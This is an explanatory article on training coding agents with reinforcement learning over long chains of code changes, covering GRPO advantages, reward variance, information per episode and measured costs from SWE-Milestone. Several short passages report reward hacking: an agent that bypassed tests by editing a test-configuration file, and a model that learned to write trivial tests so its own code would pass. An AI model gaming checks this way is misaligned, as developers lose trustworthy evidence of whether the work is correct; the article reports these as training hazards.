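# Long sequential coding episodes in reinforcement learning: compute cost, reward variance and sample efficiency

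## Coding episodes made of several changes, and how reinforcement learning uses them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, edit code, and run commands and tests until it submits a result. Developers improve these agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual training task is a single change to human-written code. Real software develops through long series of changes, each building on the one before, and an agent could in principle learn from such a series too.

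### A chain of five requests

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems of this kind. One is to build a command-line tool that searches source code. In the first request, the tool handles only Python files. It takes a folder and a list of rules, each an exact string or a regular expression (a text pattern), and prints one record per match with the file, position and language. The second request adds JavaScript and C++ and allows rules to be limited to particular languages. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code instead of its text. In these patterns, `$X` stands for any single code element, and if `$X` occurs twice, both places must hold the same text. The fourth adds selector rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

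Each request is a stage, and the whole series is a chain. The agent starts the first stage with an empty folder and each later stage with the code left from the previous one. The code after stage $i$ is therefore $y_i = \pi(x_i, y_{i-1})$, where $x_i$ is the new request, $y_{i-1}$ is the agent's previous code and $\pi$ is the agent.

Suppose the agent begins with a loop that picks out files ending in `.py`, runs each regular expression over the text and prints the word "python" in every record. This meets the first request and passes the tests. At the second stage, the agent has to change the file ending, the printed language and the handling of rules. At the third, it has to work with code elements, which the loop cannot represent, so it must add a parser, a program that turns source text into a tree of its parts, and either replace the loop or attach the parser to it. At the fifth stage,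 it must update every branch accumulated by then to handle three more languages. If the agent had put the language-specific parts behind one interface at the start, it could add Go mostly by registering another parser. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, the matching function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth stage, with a branch for each kind of rule inside a single loop.

### How reinforcement learning trains a coding agent

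*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a basic training loop that used about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub projects. The agent works in a sandbox, in this case a container with no internet access. It issues a command, sees the output and issues the next one. A turn is one message from the model, together with its tool calls and their results. When the agent submits its work, tests determine the reward. A rollout is one sampled run of this process. An episode is everything from the starting state to the last reward that training credits to the agent's actions. This definition matters more when there are several stages.

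The tests usually come from the project's own history. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) takes a change that developers accepted, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the project to its earlier state. A task enters training only if its grading script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. Grading uses target tests, which fail before the change and must pass after it, and regression tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) extract the agent's edits when it stops and apply them to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox, where the tests run. They leave out edits to test-configuration files because an earlier agent had bypassed the tests by editing one.

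*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a common reward, which is 1.0 if all tests pass on the final state of the code and 0.0 otherwise. This is a terminal reward, since it comes only when the episode ends. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses one softer version, which gives partial credit for each check that passes but sets the whole reward to zero after a single regression.

To turn a reward into learning, the trainer treats the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that gives a probability to each possible next action $a_t$ (in practice, the next token of text) in a situation $s_t$. The policy gradient then is the direction in which to move the parameters:

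$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The advantage $A_t$ is the reward minus a baseline, which represents how well the model would have done anyway. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, that the baseline is used to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns the baseline with a second network that is typically as large as the model itself.

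GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, does without the second network. In the form given in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts of one bug fix pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failed one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a successful rollout spent twenty turns in the wrong file, training reinforces those turns too and relies on many other rollouts to cancel the mistake.

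If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *MGE-PO* (2026) notes this for any group with equal rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, only a group with at least one success and one failure produces a gradient, and such groups become scarce when success is rare. *Rufus-Air* drops the groups with equal rewards and samples extra tasks to refill the batch. This keeps the batch useful but doesn't recover the computation spent on the dropped groups.

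### Where an episode ends

In a single-issue task, the episode covers one change, and the next task starts again from code that developers wrote. The hardcoded Python loop would earn its reward of 1.0 and then be discarded. Making the task larger does not change this. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) have agents take a project from one release to the next, which requires edits to 21 files on average, but they grade only the final state and never give the agent a new request that builds on its finished work. *SWE-CI* (2026) formally defines the difference. In an ordinary benchmark, the requirement depends on a fixed starting version and a fixed goal, while in *SWE-CI* it is recalculated from the code the agent has just produced.

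Stage-by-stage training splits a chain of changes into separate episodes, one per stage, each with its own tests, group and reward. Whole-chain training treats the chain as one episode, so rewards from later stages count towards actions in earlier ones.

In a hypothetical example, eight rollouts go through the code-search chain and earn a reward of 1 for each stage passed. All eight pass the first stage. Four of them hardcode Python there and pass two stages in total, while the other four build the interface and pass four. Under stage-by-stage training, all eight get the same first-stage reward, so their advantages are zero and the first-stage update favors neither design. Under whole-chain training, the total rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the hardcoding rollouts get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. These advantages also apply to the tokens that wrote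 the first loop or the first interface.

Training on each stage of a chain as a separate episode teaches the agent to work with the poor code it wrote in earlier stages. For example, if an episode starts at the second stage with hardcoded code, the agent is rewarded for making the best of that code. But nothing in the reward discourages it from writing hardcoded code in the first stage.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the sum of present and future rewards, whereas myopic training counts only the reward of the current step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, and that its myopic agent has no such incentive beyond the current step. Stage-by-stage training is myopic in this sense if a whole stage counts as one step. To encourage actions that help later stages,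 *MONA* proposes that an overseer estimate how useful an action will be later and reward it immediately. For example, a reviewer could score the first version of the search tool for how easily support for another language could be added. But this rewards a prediction, so training can teach the model no more about design than the reviewer knows. Only whole-chain training rewards the early choice according to how the later stages turn out.

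Rewarding early steps for later results can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In one of their experiments, a model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made the second step trivial. The model earned a high reward but did poorly on held-out tests. A chain with hidden tests leaves less room for this, but files from early stages survive into later ones, and an agent that can make later checks easier will be rewarded for doing so.

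Crediting a whole chain also requires deciding which stages each reward should apply to. If every token receives the total reward, as above, tokens in the fourth stage are credited for a success in the second. *DeepSeekMath* has a variant for step-by-step rewards that normalises each reward, then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. On the code-search chain, tokens in the first stage would be credited with all five results, and tokens in the last stage with only the fifth.

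### Fresh sessions between stages

Orlanski and colleagues start every stage in a new container and carry over only the working folder. The model does not see its earlier conversation, so it must infer its earlier intentions from the code. This resembles real maintenance, but it splits a whole-chain rollout into five separate texts, and nothing in the first text links it to a test result at the fifth stage. The trainer has to record which sessions belong together and explicitly assign later rewards to earlier sessions.

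Rewarding one session for the results of others is feasible, but the signal is noisy. The agents in *Learning to Remember* (2026) take notes in some sessions and answer questions in others. The reward for a note-taking session is the average outcome of the question sessions in the same trajectory, plus a smaller term for valid tool calls. *Traverse* (2026) studies web-search agents whose history is compressed whenever it grows too long, which also splits one run into several training samples. It identifies copying one advantage to all segments as a source of variance, and trains on the final segment alone to avoid this. That is sensible for search, but on a chain of code changes it would discard the first stage, where the design choice is made.

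Another difficulty is that rollouts can begin the same stage from different states. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in agents that keep a memory across conversations. Once the rollouts in a group have stored different things, they no longer face the same situation, but GRPO compares them as if they did. The same problem occurs with code. By the third stage, eight rollouts have eight different codebases, and a pass from a tidy codebase need not reflect better work at that stage than a failure from a tangled one. *Memory-R2* saves the state before a session, reruns that session alone several times from the saved state, and compares the reruns with one another. This judges the session fairly, but the local reward comes straight after the rerun, before any later session can expose a bad decision. *Memory-R2* therefore keeps the comparison of whole trajectories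 as well.

The agent has not read the second request when it works on the first stage, so even with perfect credit assignment it can only learn habits that raise reward on average over many different chains. Training on a few chains will probably not be enough.

### Why later stages might be worth paying for

Tests check a program's behaviour, so a program can pass all of them even if the same block of code is copied into six places. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) lists such conflicts between correct behaviour and understandable code among the reasons why one score rarely captures what developers want. Researchers who chain several changes into one episode hope that each change will reveal problems that the tests for the previous one missed.

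Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an agent's code can make later changes harder, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed all regression tests and still failed the target tests of the original issue, as the human code did. The same model then tried to resolve the original issue in both the human and the agent version. In twelve of sixteen pairings of model and benchmark, it did worse on the agent's code, and the largest drop in success rate was from 45.2% to 32.0%. They ran each condition once, and on one benchmark the comparison rested on only 16 tasks, so individual gaps mean little, but the direction is fairly consistent. Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain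 the drops, while small differences in input validation and error handling explained them better.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents also did worse on their own earlier code, but the disadvantage vanished where that code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the next task. The disadvantage came from inherited failures, which are tests of an earlier stage that already fail in the code from which a later stage starts. This result is similar to the earlier one, since careless input validation is also faulty behaviour, though the tests did not cover it. Together, the two results are stronger evidence that later stages expose hidden defects than that they expose duplication. Poor structure may instead affect cost, since Orlanski and colleagues found that it was associated with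 a higher cost of the next stage but hardly at all with its pass rate. If so, a reward based only on passing tests would miss much of what chains are supposed to teach.

### Cost, variance and the number of rollouts

Whether the signal is practical to obtain depends first on how much compute an episode uses. In two weeks, Yan and colleagues at Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, all on single-issue tasks. In the runs they traced, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. A five-stage episode requires the work of a single-issue task five times before the last reward arrives. Episodes differ in length, so the fair way to compare their compute use is per stage-run, meaning one attempt at one stage.

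The second quantity is the variance of the reward, or how much it differs between rollouts of the same task by the same model. Most of this variance comes from the agent's choices, but the grader can add some. Yan and colleagues checked 500 reference solutions and found that the verdicts on 15 changed with the execution conditions. For 11 of those, blocking outbound network traffic was enough to change the verdict. The third quantity is the number of rollouts needed for a given improvement, which rises with the variance and with the share of groups that are not mixed. Multiplying this number by the compute used per episode gives the total compute needed for the improvement.

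## How episode length affects reward variance and the number of rollouts

With rewards of 0 and 1, only mixed groups produce a gradient, so the usefulness of a longer episode depends first on how often its groups are mixed. Let $P$ be the success rate of the whole episode and $G$ the number of rollouts in a group. If the rollouts are independent, all of them succeed with probability $P^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-P)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

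$$\Pr(\text{mixed}) = 1 - P^G - (1-P)^G$$

*Where Groups Split* (2026) gives a probability of about 66% that eight rollouts all succeed or all fail when the success rate is 5%.

When a chain earns its reward only if every stage passes, $P$ falls quickly as stages are added. If the agent passes each stage with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier results, a chain of $k$ stages succeeds with probability $0.5^k$. The table gives the result for groups of eight and the most information one pass-or-fail reward can carry.

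| Stages in the chain | Success rate of the chain | Share of groups that are mixed | Stage-runs per mixed group | Most information per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.2% | 8 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 12.5% | 65.6% | 37 | 0.54 bits |
| 6 | 1.6% | 11.8% | 405 | 0.12 bits |

About 11.8% of groups of eight six-stage rollouts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. Each group uses 48 stage-runs, so the trainer needs an average of $48/0.118 \approx 405$ stage-runs per mixed group. Larger groups would not reduce this much, because one rollout in 64 succeeds, so each success takes an average of 384 stage-runs at any group size. Stopping each rollout at its first failed stage saves more and doesn't change the reward, which is already certain to be zero. The average rollout then runs just under two stages, and the number of stage-runs per mixed group falls from about 405 to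 about 133.

At six stages, about 95% of the mixed groups contain only one success. That success gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38, whether the rollout failed at the start or passed five stages and failed the last.

### Length matters through the success rate

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that outcome-only signals become uninformative as tasks grow longer. However, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures depends on length only through the success rate $P$. If the agent passes each stage with probability 0.9, a six-stage chain succeeds 53% of the time, and 99% of groups of eight rollouts are mixed. With a single stage, only 57% are mixed, because all eight rollouts often pass.

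Even then, single stages need fewer stage-runs to produce a mixed group, 14 against 48 for the chain. The gap narrows as the stages get easier, and at a stage success rate of 99% the figures are 104 and 125. An all-or-nothing chain of easy stages therefore needs only slightly more stage-runs per mixed group than the same stages in isolation, while a chain of hard stages needs many times more.

*DRIFT* (2026), a method that treats training problems differently according to their difficulty, counts a problem as medium-difficulty if at least 80% of its groups are mixed. For groups of eight, that means a success rate between about 18% and 82%. A six-stage chain falls in this band only if the agent passes each stage between 75% and 97% of the time. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected signal from correct answers shrinks in proportion to the success rate as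 that rate approaches zero, so each additional stage that the agent passes half the time roughly halves that signal.

Training runs can reach this state without chains. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) examines models trained too long on example answers before reinforcement learning, and reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point.

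### How much information a reward carries

A reward that is 1 with probability $P$ and 0 otherwise carries at most

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at $P = 0.5$. A nearly certain failure surprises nobody and so carries very little. Divided by the number of stages, the figures in the table come to 1, 0.18 and 0.019 bits per stage-run, a fifty-fold drop from one stage to six.

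Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) uses this quantity to argue against long episodes in general. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token and receives the correct answer every time, which Ord values at up to 16 bits per token early in training and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit. Ord guesses that agent tasks at the edge of what models could then do take a million tokens per episode, and concludes that a model can learn at most about a millionth as much from them per unit of compute as pre-training offers.

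*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit to individual actions, offers a better-grounded length for coding episodes. It cites a SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If each stage of a six-stage chain took that many tokens and passed half the time, an all-or-nothing reward for the whole chain would provide at most one bit of information per 6.8 million tokens.

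Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reaches a similar estimate and adds an experiment with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, so the rewards could carry at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA had 3 million parameters and did as well as training the whole model. This is consistent with the rewards carrying little information, though it doesn't measure how much the model learned from them. It also weakens the pessimistic reading, since 320,000 bits were evidently enough to make the model better at mathematics.

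The argument sets an upper limit, and Ord notes that learning can fall short of it and that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that presents its explanation as speculative, focuses on the second point. It argues that most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to a given task, while a reward for finishing the task concerns only that task. The post also notes that further training on a model's own successful attempts does worse than policy gradients, even though it provides a signal at every token. This result is hard to explain if only the number of bits matters.

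This reply works well for single-issue tasks and less well for long chains. The post includes the caveat that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds reasonably often, because otherwise almost no rollout succeeds and the rewards never provide the few relevant bits. The six-stage chain, at 0.12 bits, has this problem.

Rewarding each stage greatly raises the limit on information per episode. Six independent stages, each with a 50% chance of passing, provide up to 6 bits if the trainer uses each result separately, and up to 2.3 bits if it uses only the number passed. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score, but even a few would be much more than the 0.12 bits from a single pass-or-fail reward for all six stages.

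### One reward for many actions

The number of rollouts also depends on the variance of the policy gradient. In its simplest form, the estimate from one rollout of $H$ actions is

$$\hat g = r\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum, called a score, is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The single reward $r$ multiplies all of them. In a given situation, the scores average to zero over the actions the model might have taken, so their sum behaves like a random walk (*The Optimal Token Baseline*, 2026), and its expected squared length grows with the number of actions. Even if only one of a thousand actions decided the result, the other 999 scores add noise to the update, and averaging out that noise takes many rollouts.

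Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, turn this into a bound. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $V$ the variance of the one-rollout estimate, and $\nu = V/\lVert g\rVert^2$ the noise scale, which compares the noise with the signal. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared length of a score is at most $C$, then

$$V \le CH, \qquad \nu \le \frac{CH}{\lVert g\rVert^2} - 1$$

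The noise scale $\nu$ determines how many rollouts are needed to estimate the direction with a given accuracy. With a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is approximately proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. When $B$ equals $\nu$, the estimate reaches 71% of its best possible alignment. If $\nu$ doubles, the batch must also double to maintain that alignment.

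In two simulated control tasks with the reward given only at the end, GRPO's measured noise scale grew about linearly with episode length or somewhat more slowly. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, a factor of 40, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum (a factor of 41) and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (a factor of 28). The policies were small networks, and the true gradient grew with episode length, which would not happen in a task that gives a reward only if every one of a series of hard stages succeeds.

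### Linear or exponential growth

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *From Outcomes to Actions* that a correct action can end in success or failure depending on every action sampled after it, and that the resulting variance can grow exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. They don't prove this rate. Taken literally, it cannot hold for a pass-or-fail reward, whose variance is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of passing, and never exceeds 0.25, however long the episode.

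The noise can grow exponentially relative to the signal, though. For a chain of stages with overall success rate $P$, the variance of the reward divided by its squared mean is $(1-P)/P$. If each stage succeeds 50% of the time, this ratio is 1 for one stage, 7 for three and 63 for six. Improvements shrink along with the mean, so raising one stage's success rate from 50% to 55% raises the success rate of a six-stage chain only from 1.56% to 1.72%. The linear bound from Wei and colleagues assumes that the gradient does not shrink with length, and they note that the bound would grow faster if it did. The signal-to-noise theorem behind h1, a method that lengthens tasks gradually, concerns the same problem.

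Zhang says that the horizon alone does not give a universal multiplier for the variance, which also depends on how the scores of different actions vary together, on the baseline and on which trajectories the model produces. Earlier in the same survey, Zhang less carefully describes the signal-to-noise ratio per action as roughly 100 times worse for 100 turns than for one. The rejection of a universal multiplier is the better guide, because equally long chains can have very different variances. Six stages have a relative variance of 0.88 at a 90% success rate per stage, but 63 at 50%.

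*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also helps separate the two effects. It uses evolution strategies, which randomly change a model's parameters and keep the changes that raise the reward. This removes the sum of scores, and with it the variance that comes directly from the number of actions. According to the paper, longer tasks can still be harder for this method because rewards may become rarer or distinguish less between good and bad rollouts. A different gradient estimator can therefore remove the random walk but not the falling success rate.

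### What a better baseline can save

GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average reward from the start of the task. Jiang and colleagues show that this fixed baseline can become inaccurate later in a rollout. They trained agents on multi-turn search, where a successful search greatly raises the chance of a correct final answer. As they allowed more turns, the gap between the actual chance of success and the baseline could grow large. The extra variance rises with the square of that gap.

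In the six-stage chain, the fixed baseline is about 0.016, but the chance of success after five passed stages is 0.5. At that point, the average squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.48, nearly double the 0.25 that a baseline of 0.5 would give. Only one rollout in 32 gets that far, but these include every successful rollout.

A critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards, can adjust the baseline as the episode proceeds. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, using a 4-billion-parameter model. PPO did better by up to 5.9 percentage points at 128 and 512 rollouts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. One version of PPO needed 91 GPU-hours at 128 rollouts to match GRPO's result from 342 GPU-hours at 512, although GRPO used 18–29% less GPU time at 2,048. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the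 margins are uncertain. Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, which suggests that a critic would be more useful on chains, where each rollout takes several times as much compute.

### Theory in which length hardly matters

Some results in reinforcement learning theory seem to contradict this. They concern how many episodes an algorithm needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a tabular problem, which has few enough states and actions to list in a table. Jiang and Agarwal asked in *Open Problem* (2018) whether long horizons make such problems harder when the total reward per episode is at most 1. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to $SAH/\varepsilon^2$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps.

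Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture two years later in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* with a method whose needs grow only logarithmically with $H$, but which takes exponential time to run. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then gave an efficient algorithm that needs about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

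episodes, up to logarithmic factors. To leading order, this matches what a problem with a single step would require.

These theorems count episodes, and a six-stage episode still requires six stage-runs, so compute grows with length. Their algorithm also keeps statistics on every state and deliberately explores states with little data. It assumes that an action has the same effects at every step, so experience from early steps informs later ones. For a coding agent, the state includes the whole codebase and the conversation so far, so the agent will almost never encounter the same state twice. $S$ is then astronomically large, and the bound is too large to be useful. GRPO also lacks this kind of deliberate exploration. The results still show that length alone need not greatly increase the number of episodes needed for learning when experience from one step transfers to others.

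Theory closer to coding agents assumes the learner sees only the final outcome. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that efficient learning is possible from one binary label per episode if the labels follow a model with a limited number of unknown parameters. For more general problems, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that grows with $H^3$, under assumptions about how widely the possible policies spread over states and how well the learner can represent rewards and values.

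They also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions of the reward function, while rewards at each step require only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is an artificial worst case, but its difficulty comes from hidden intermediate results rather than episode length.

### When a longer chain needs fewer rollouts

Extra stages can also help by making the consequences of an early choice easier to detect. Suppose the agent either hardcodes the first version of the code-search tool or builds an interface. Both designs pass the first stage equally often, but the interface raises the success rate of every later stage by 5 percentage points. Single-stage episodes would not reveal this difference, however many rollouts were run.

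Let the reward be the number of stages passed out of $k$, let each stage pass with probability $p = 0.5$ before the improvement, and let the stages be independent. The two designs differ by $(k-1)\delta$ in average reward, where $\delta = 0.05$, and the variance of the reward is about $kp(1-p)$. A standard test that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference then needs

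$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,k\,p(1-p)}{\big((k-1)\,\delta\big)^2}$$

rollouts of each design. For three stages, this is about 1,180 rollouts, and for ten stages, 194. The average difference grows from 0.10 to 0.45 stages passed, while the standard deviation grows only from 0.87 to 1.58. The ten-stage version is cheaper in compute too, at 1,940 stage-runs per design against 3,530. Most of that saving comes early, since even an endless chain would need about 1,570.

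At ten stages, both designs together take 388 rollouts, or 49 groups of eight. Training doesn't involve a significance test, and the rollouts can come from different tasks. If building interfaces helps across many chains, each chain contributes some evidence. The smallest terminal-agent runs by Wei and colleagues used 25,600 rollouts, though each rollout was far shorter than a ten-stage chain would be.

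The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following table shows. All figures are per design.

| Reward | Rollouts, 3 stages | Stage-runs, 3 stages | Rollouts, 10 stages | Stage-runs, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages passed, independent stages | 1,180 | 3,530 | 194 | 1,940 |
| Number of stages passed, correlation of 0.3 | 1,880 | 5,650 | 717 | 7,170 |
| All or nothing, independent stages | 2,710 | 8,120 | 14,600 | 146,000 |

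The advantage of longer episodes disappears when the reward is all-or-nothing. The better design raises the success rate of the ten-stage chain from 0.10% to 0.23%, but successes are so rare that it takes 14,600 rollouts of each design to detect the difference.

The effect must also persist beyond the second stage. If the interface helps only at that stage, later stages add noise but no signal, and the ten-stage chain needs 15,700 rollouts per design, compared with 4,710 for the three-stage chain.

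Correlation between stages is harder to avoid. If the results of any two stages have a correlation of $\rho$ among rollouts with the same design, the variance of the total is $1+(k-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the stages were uncorrelated. The longer chain still needs fewer rollouts than the three-stage chain, but above a correlation of about 0.15 it needs more stage-runs. Some positive correlation is likely, because later stages can inherit a bug that is unrelated to the choice of design and makes several of them fail. The trainer then needs many more rollouts to tell whether failures come from the design or from chance.

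## SWE-Milestone: the cost of running a long chain of changes

SWE-Milestone is a benchmark that tests coding agents on long chains of changes from real projects, so it provides measured costs and success rates for such work. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) originally called it EvoClaw, which is also the title of their paper. It has 98 stages, called milestones, from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Each project supplies one chain of 9 to 23 milestones, with an average of 14.

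### Stages, dependencies and snapshots

A milestone combines the commits (recorded code changes) that served one development goal. In one milestone from go-zero, a framework for web services, the agent has to switch to a new major version of a database library, which changes the import path and the way code attaches to each database command. The developers' solution to a milestone changed 570 lines in 27 files on average. A milestone has about 17 target tests and 6,218 regression tests, and Deng and colleagues estimate that a typical milestone would take a developer one to three days.

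A graph of 109 dependencies determines the order of the tasks. The agent reads a list of available tasks, completes one and tags it in the version-control system. A later task becomes available once the agent has tagged every task that must come before it. The tagged work does not have to pass its tests, so an agent that gets an early task wrong goes on to build on the faulty code.

The tag also starts the grading. The benchmark software copies a snapshot of the agent's code into a separate container and runs the tests there while the agent continues working. One run therefore gives about 14 graded results. In training, this would provide a reward for every stage with little computation beyond running the tests. A trainer who wanted only a terminal reward could use the snapshots to stop a rollout at its first failed stage.

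Unlike SlopCodeBench, SWE-Milestone keeps the agent in one session for the whole chain, but that session still grows longer than a model can process at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, summarizes the earlier conversation when the session reaches about 160,000 tokens, so a trainer would again have to handle several separate texts per chain.

### What a chain costs

Deng and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and agent program and reported the average cost per chain for each. The table shows five of these combinations, with the cost per stage (a fourteenth of the chain) and the cost of a GRPO group of eight rollouts.

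| Model and agent program | Cost per chain | Cost per stage | Eight rollouts of a chain | Hours per chain | Turns per chain | Output tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | $88.22 | $6.30 | $706 | 2.7 | 1,891 | 578,000 |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, OpenHands | $30.13 | $2.15 | $241 | 18.75 | 1,047 | 553,000 |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | $25.01 | $1.79 | $200 | 8.2 | 1,109 | 392,000 |
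| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | $12.10 | $0.86 | $97 | 5.0 | 1,512 | 255,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | $3.57 | $0.26 | $29 | 11.9 | 1,846 | 598,000 |

With Opus 4.6, one attempt at an average stage costs about $6.30, so a group of eight attempts costs about $50. A group of eight whole chains contains 112 stage attempts and costs about $706. If the reward comes only at the end of the chain, the trainer has to spend all of that before comparing any two rollouts.

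A stage does not seem to take much more work in a chain than in isolation. Deng and colleagues compared the number of turns agents used on the same stages in both settings. In a chain, agents needed slightly more turns at the start, then fewer in the first half (a median of about 0.83 times as many as in isolation), because they already knew the project. The number rose towards the end as they spent more effort on accumulated errors.

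Running 25,600 chains, the number of rollouts in the smallest terminal-agent training runs by Wei and colleagues, would cost about $2.3 million at Opus 4.6's price and about $91,000 at MiniMax M2.5's.

These are API prices, which are what outside customers pay, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of training. MiniMax M2.5 used about as many turns and output tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost a twenty-fifth as much, presumably because of differences in model size and providers' margins. A company that trains its own model pays for processors instead of a provider's margin, but it also pays for gradient updates and sandboxes. Cost also depends on the effort setting. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.99 per stage at medium effort and $4.17 at extra-high effort, yet it passes about the same share of stages (29.6% and 27.6%).

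Running time may be the harder limit. A trainer can run many chains at once, but the agent works through each chain's stages in order, so an update that waits for complete chains takes at least as long as one chain. 100 consecutive updates would take more than 11 days at 2.7 hours per chain, and 78 days at the 18.75 hours that GPT 5.3-Codex needed in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. Trainers can avoid some of the waiting by starting new rollouts before the last update is finished, but those rollouts come from an outdated version of the model.

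Deng and colleagues attribute the long times in OpenHands to its high limit of 3,000 iterations per stage, which lets a stuck agent keep retrying. That explanation is doubtful for GPT 5.3-Codex, which took slightly fewer turns in OpenHands than in OpenAI's Codex CLI but spent about 64 seconds on each turn instead of 27. Slow model servers or long-running commands would explain this better than extra attempts, and a trainer with its own servers might get much shorter times.

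Seven chains are enough for a benchmark but probably far too few for training, and building more would add to the expense. Deng and colleagues built theirs with DeepCommit, a set of language-model agents that group commits into milestones, infer the dependencies between them and check that the reordered code still builds and runs its tests. DeepCommit could produce more chains, but people still have to guide the setup of the test environments and check the task descriptions. It also works poorly on histories of more than about 30,000 changed lines.

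### How well agents did

Deng and colleagues also tested agents on each stage in isolation, starting from the developers' code. With partial credit, the strongest models scored over 80% on isolated stages, but the best score in chains was 38%, by Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. On stages from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in isolation and 21.1% in the chain. Gemini 3 Pro fully resolved the most stages in chains, at 13.4%. A stage counts as resolved if it passes all its target and regression tests. Most of the stages that agents resolved came early in the chain and depended on few others.

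The isolated scores are high partly because of how the benchmark was prepared. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each stage in isolation, looked at the target tests it failed, and added any information missing from the task description. The 80% figure therefore shows that the stages are solvable, but it would overestimate performance on ordinary maintenance requests, which are often vaguer.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of a stage's target tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

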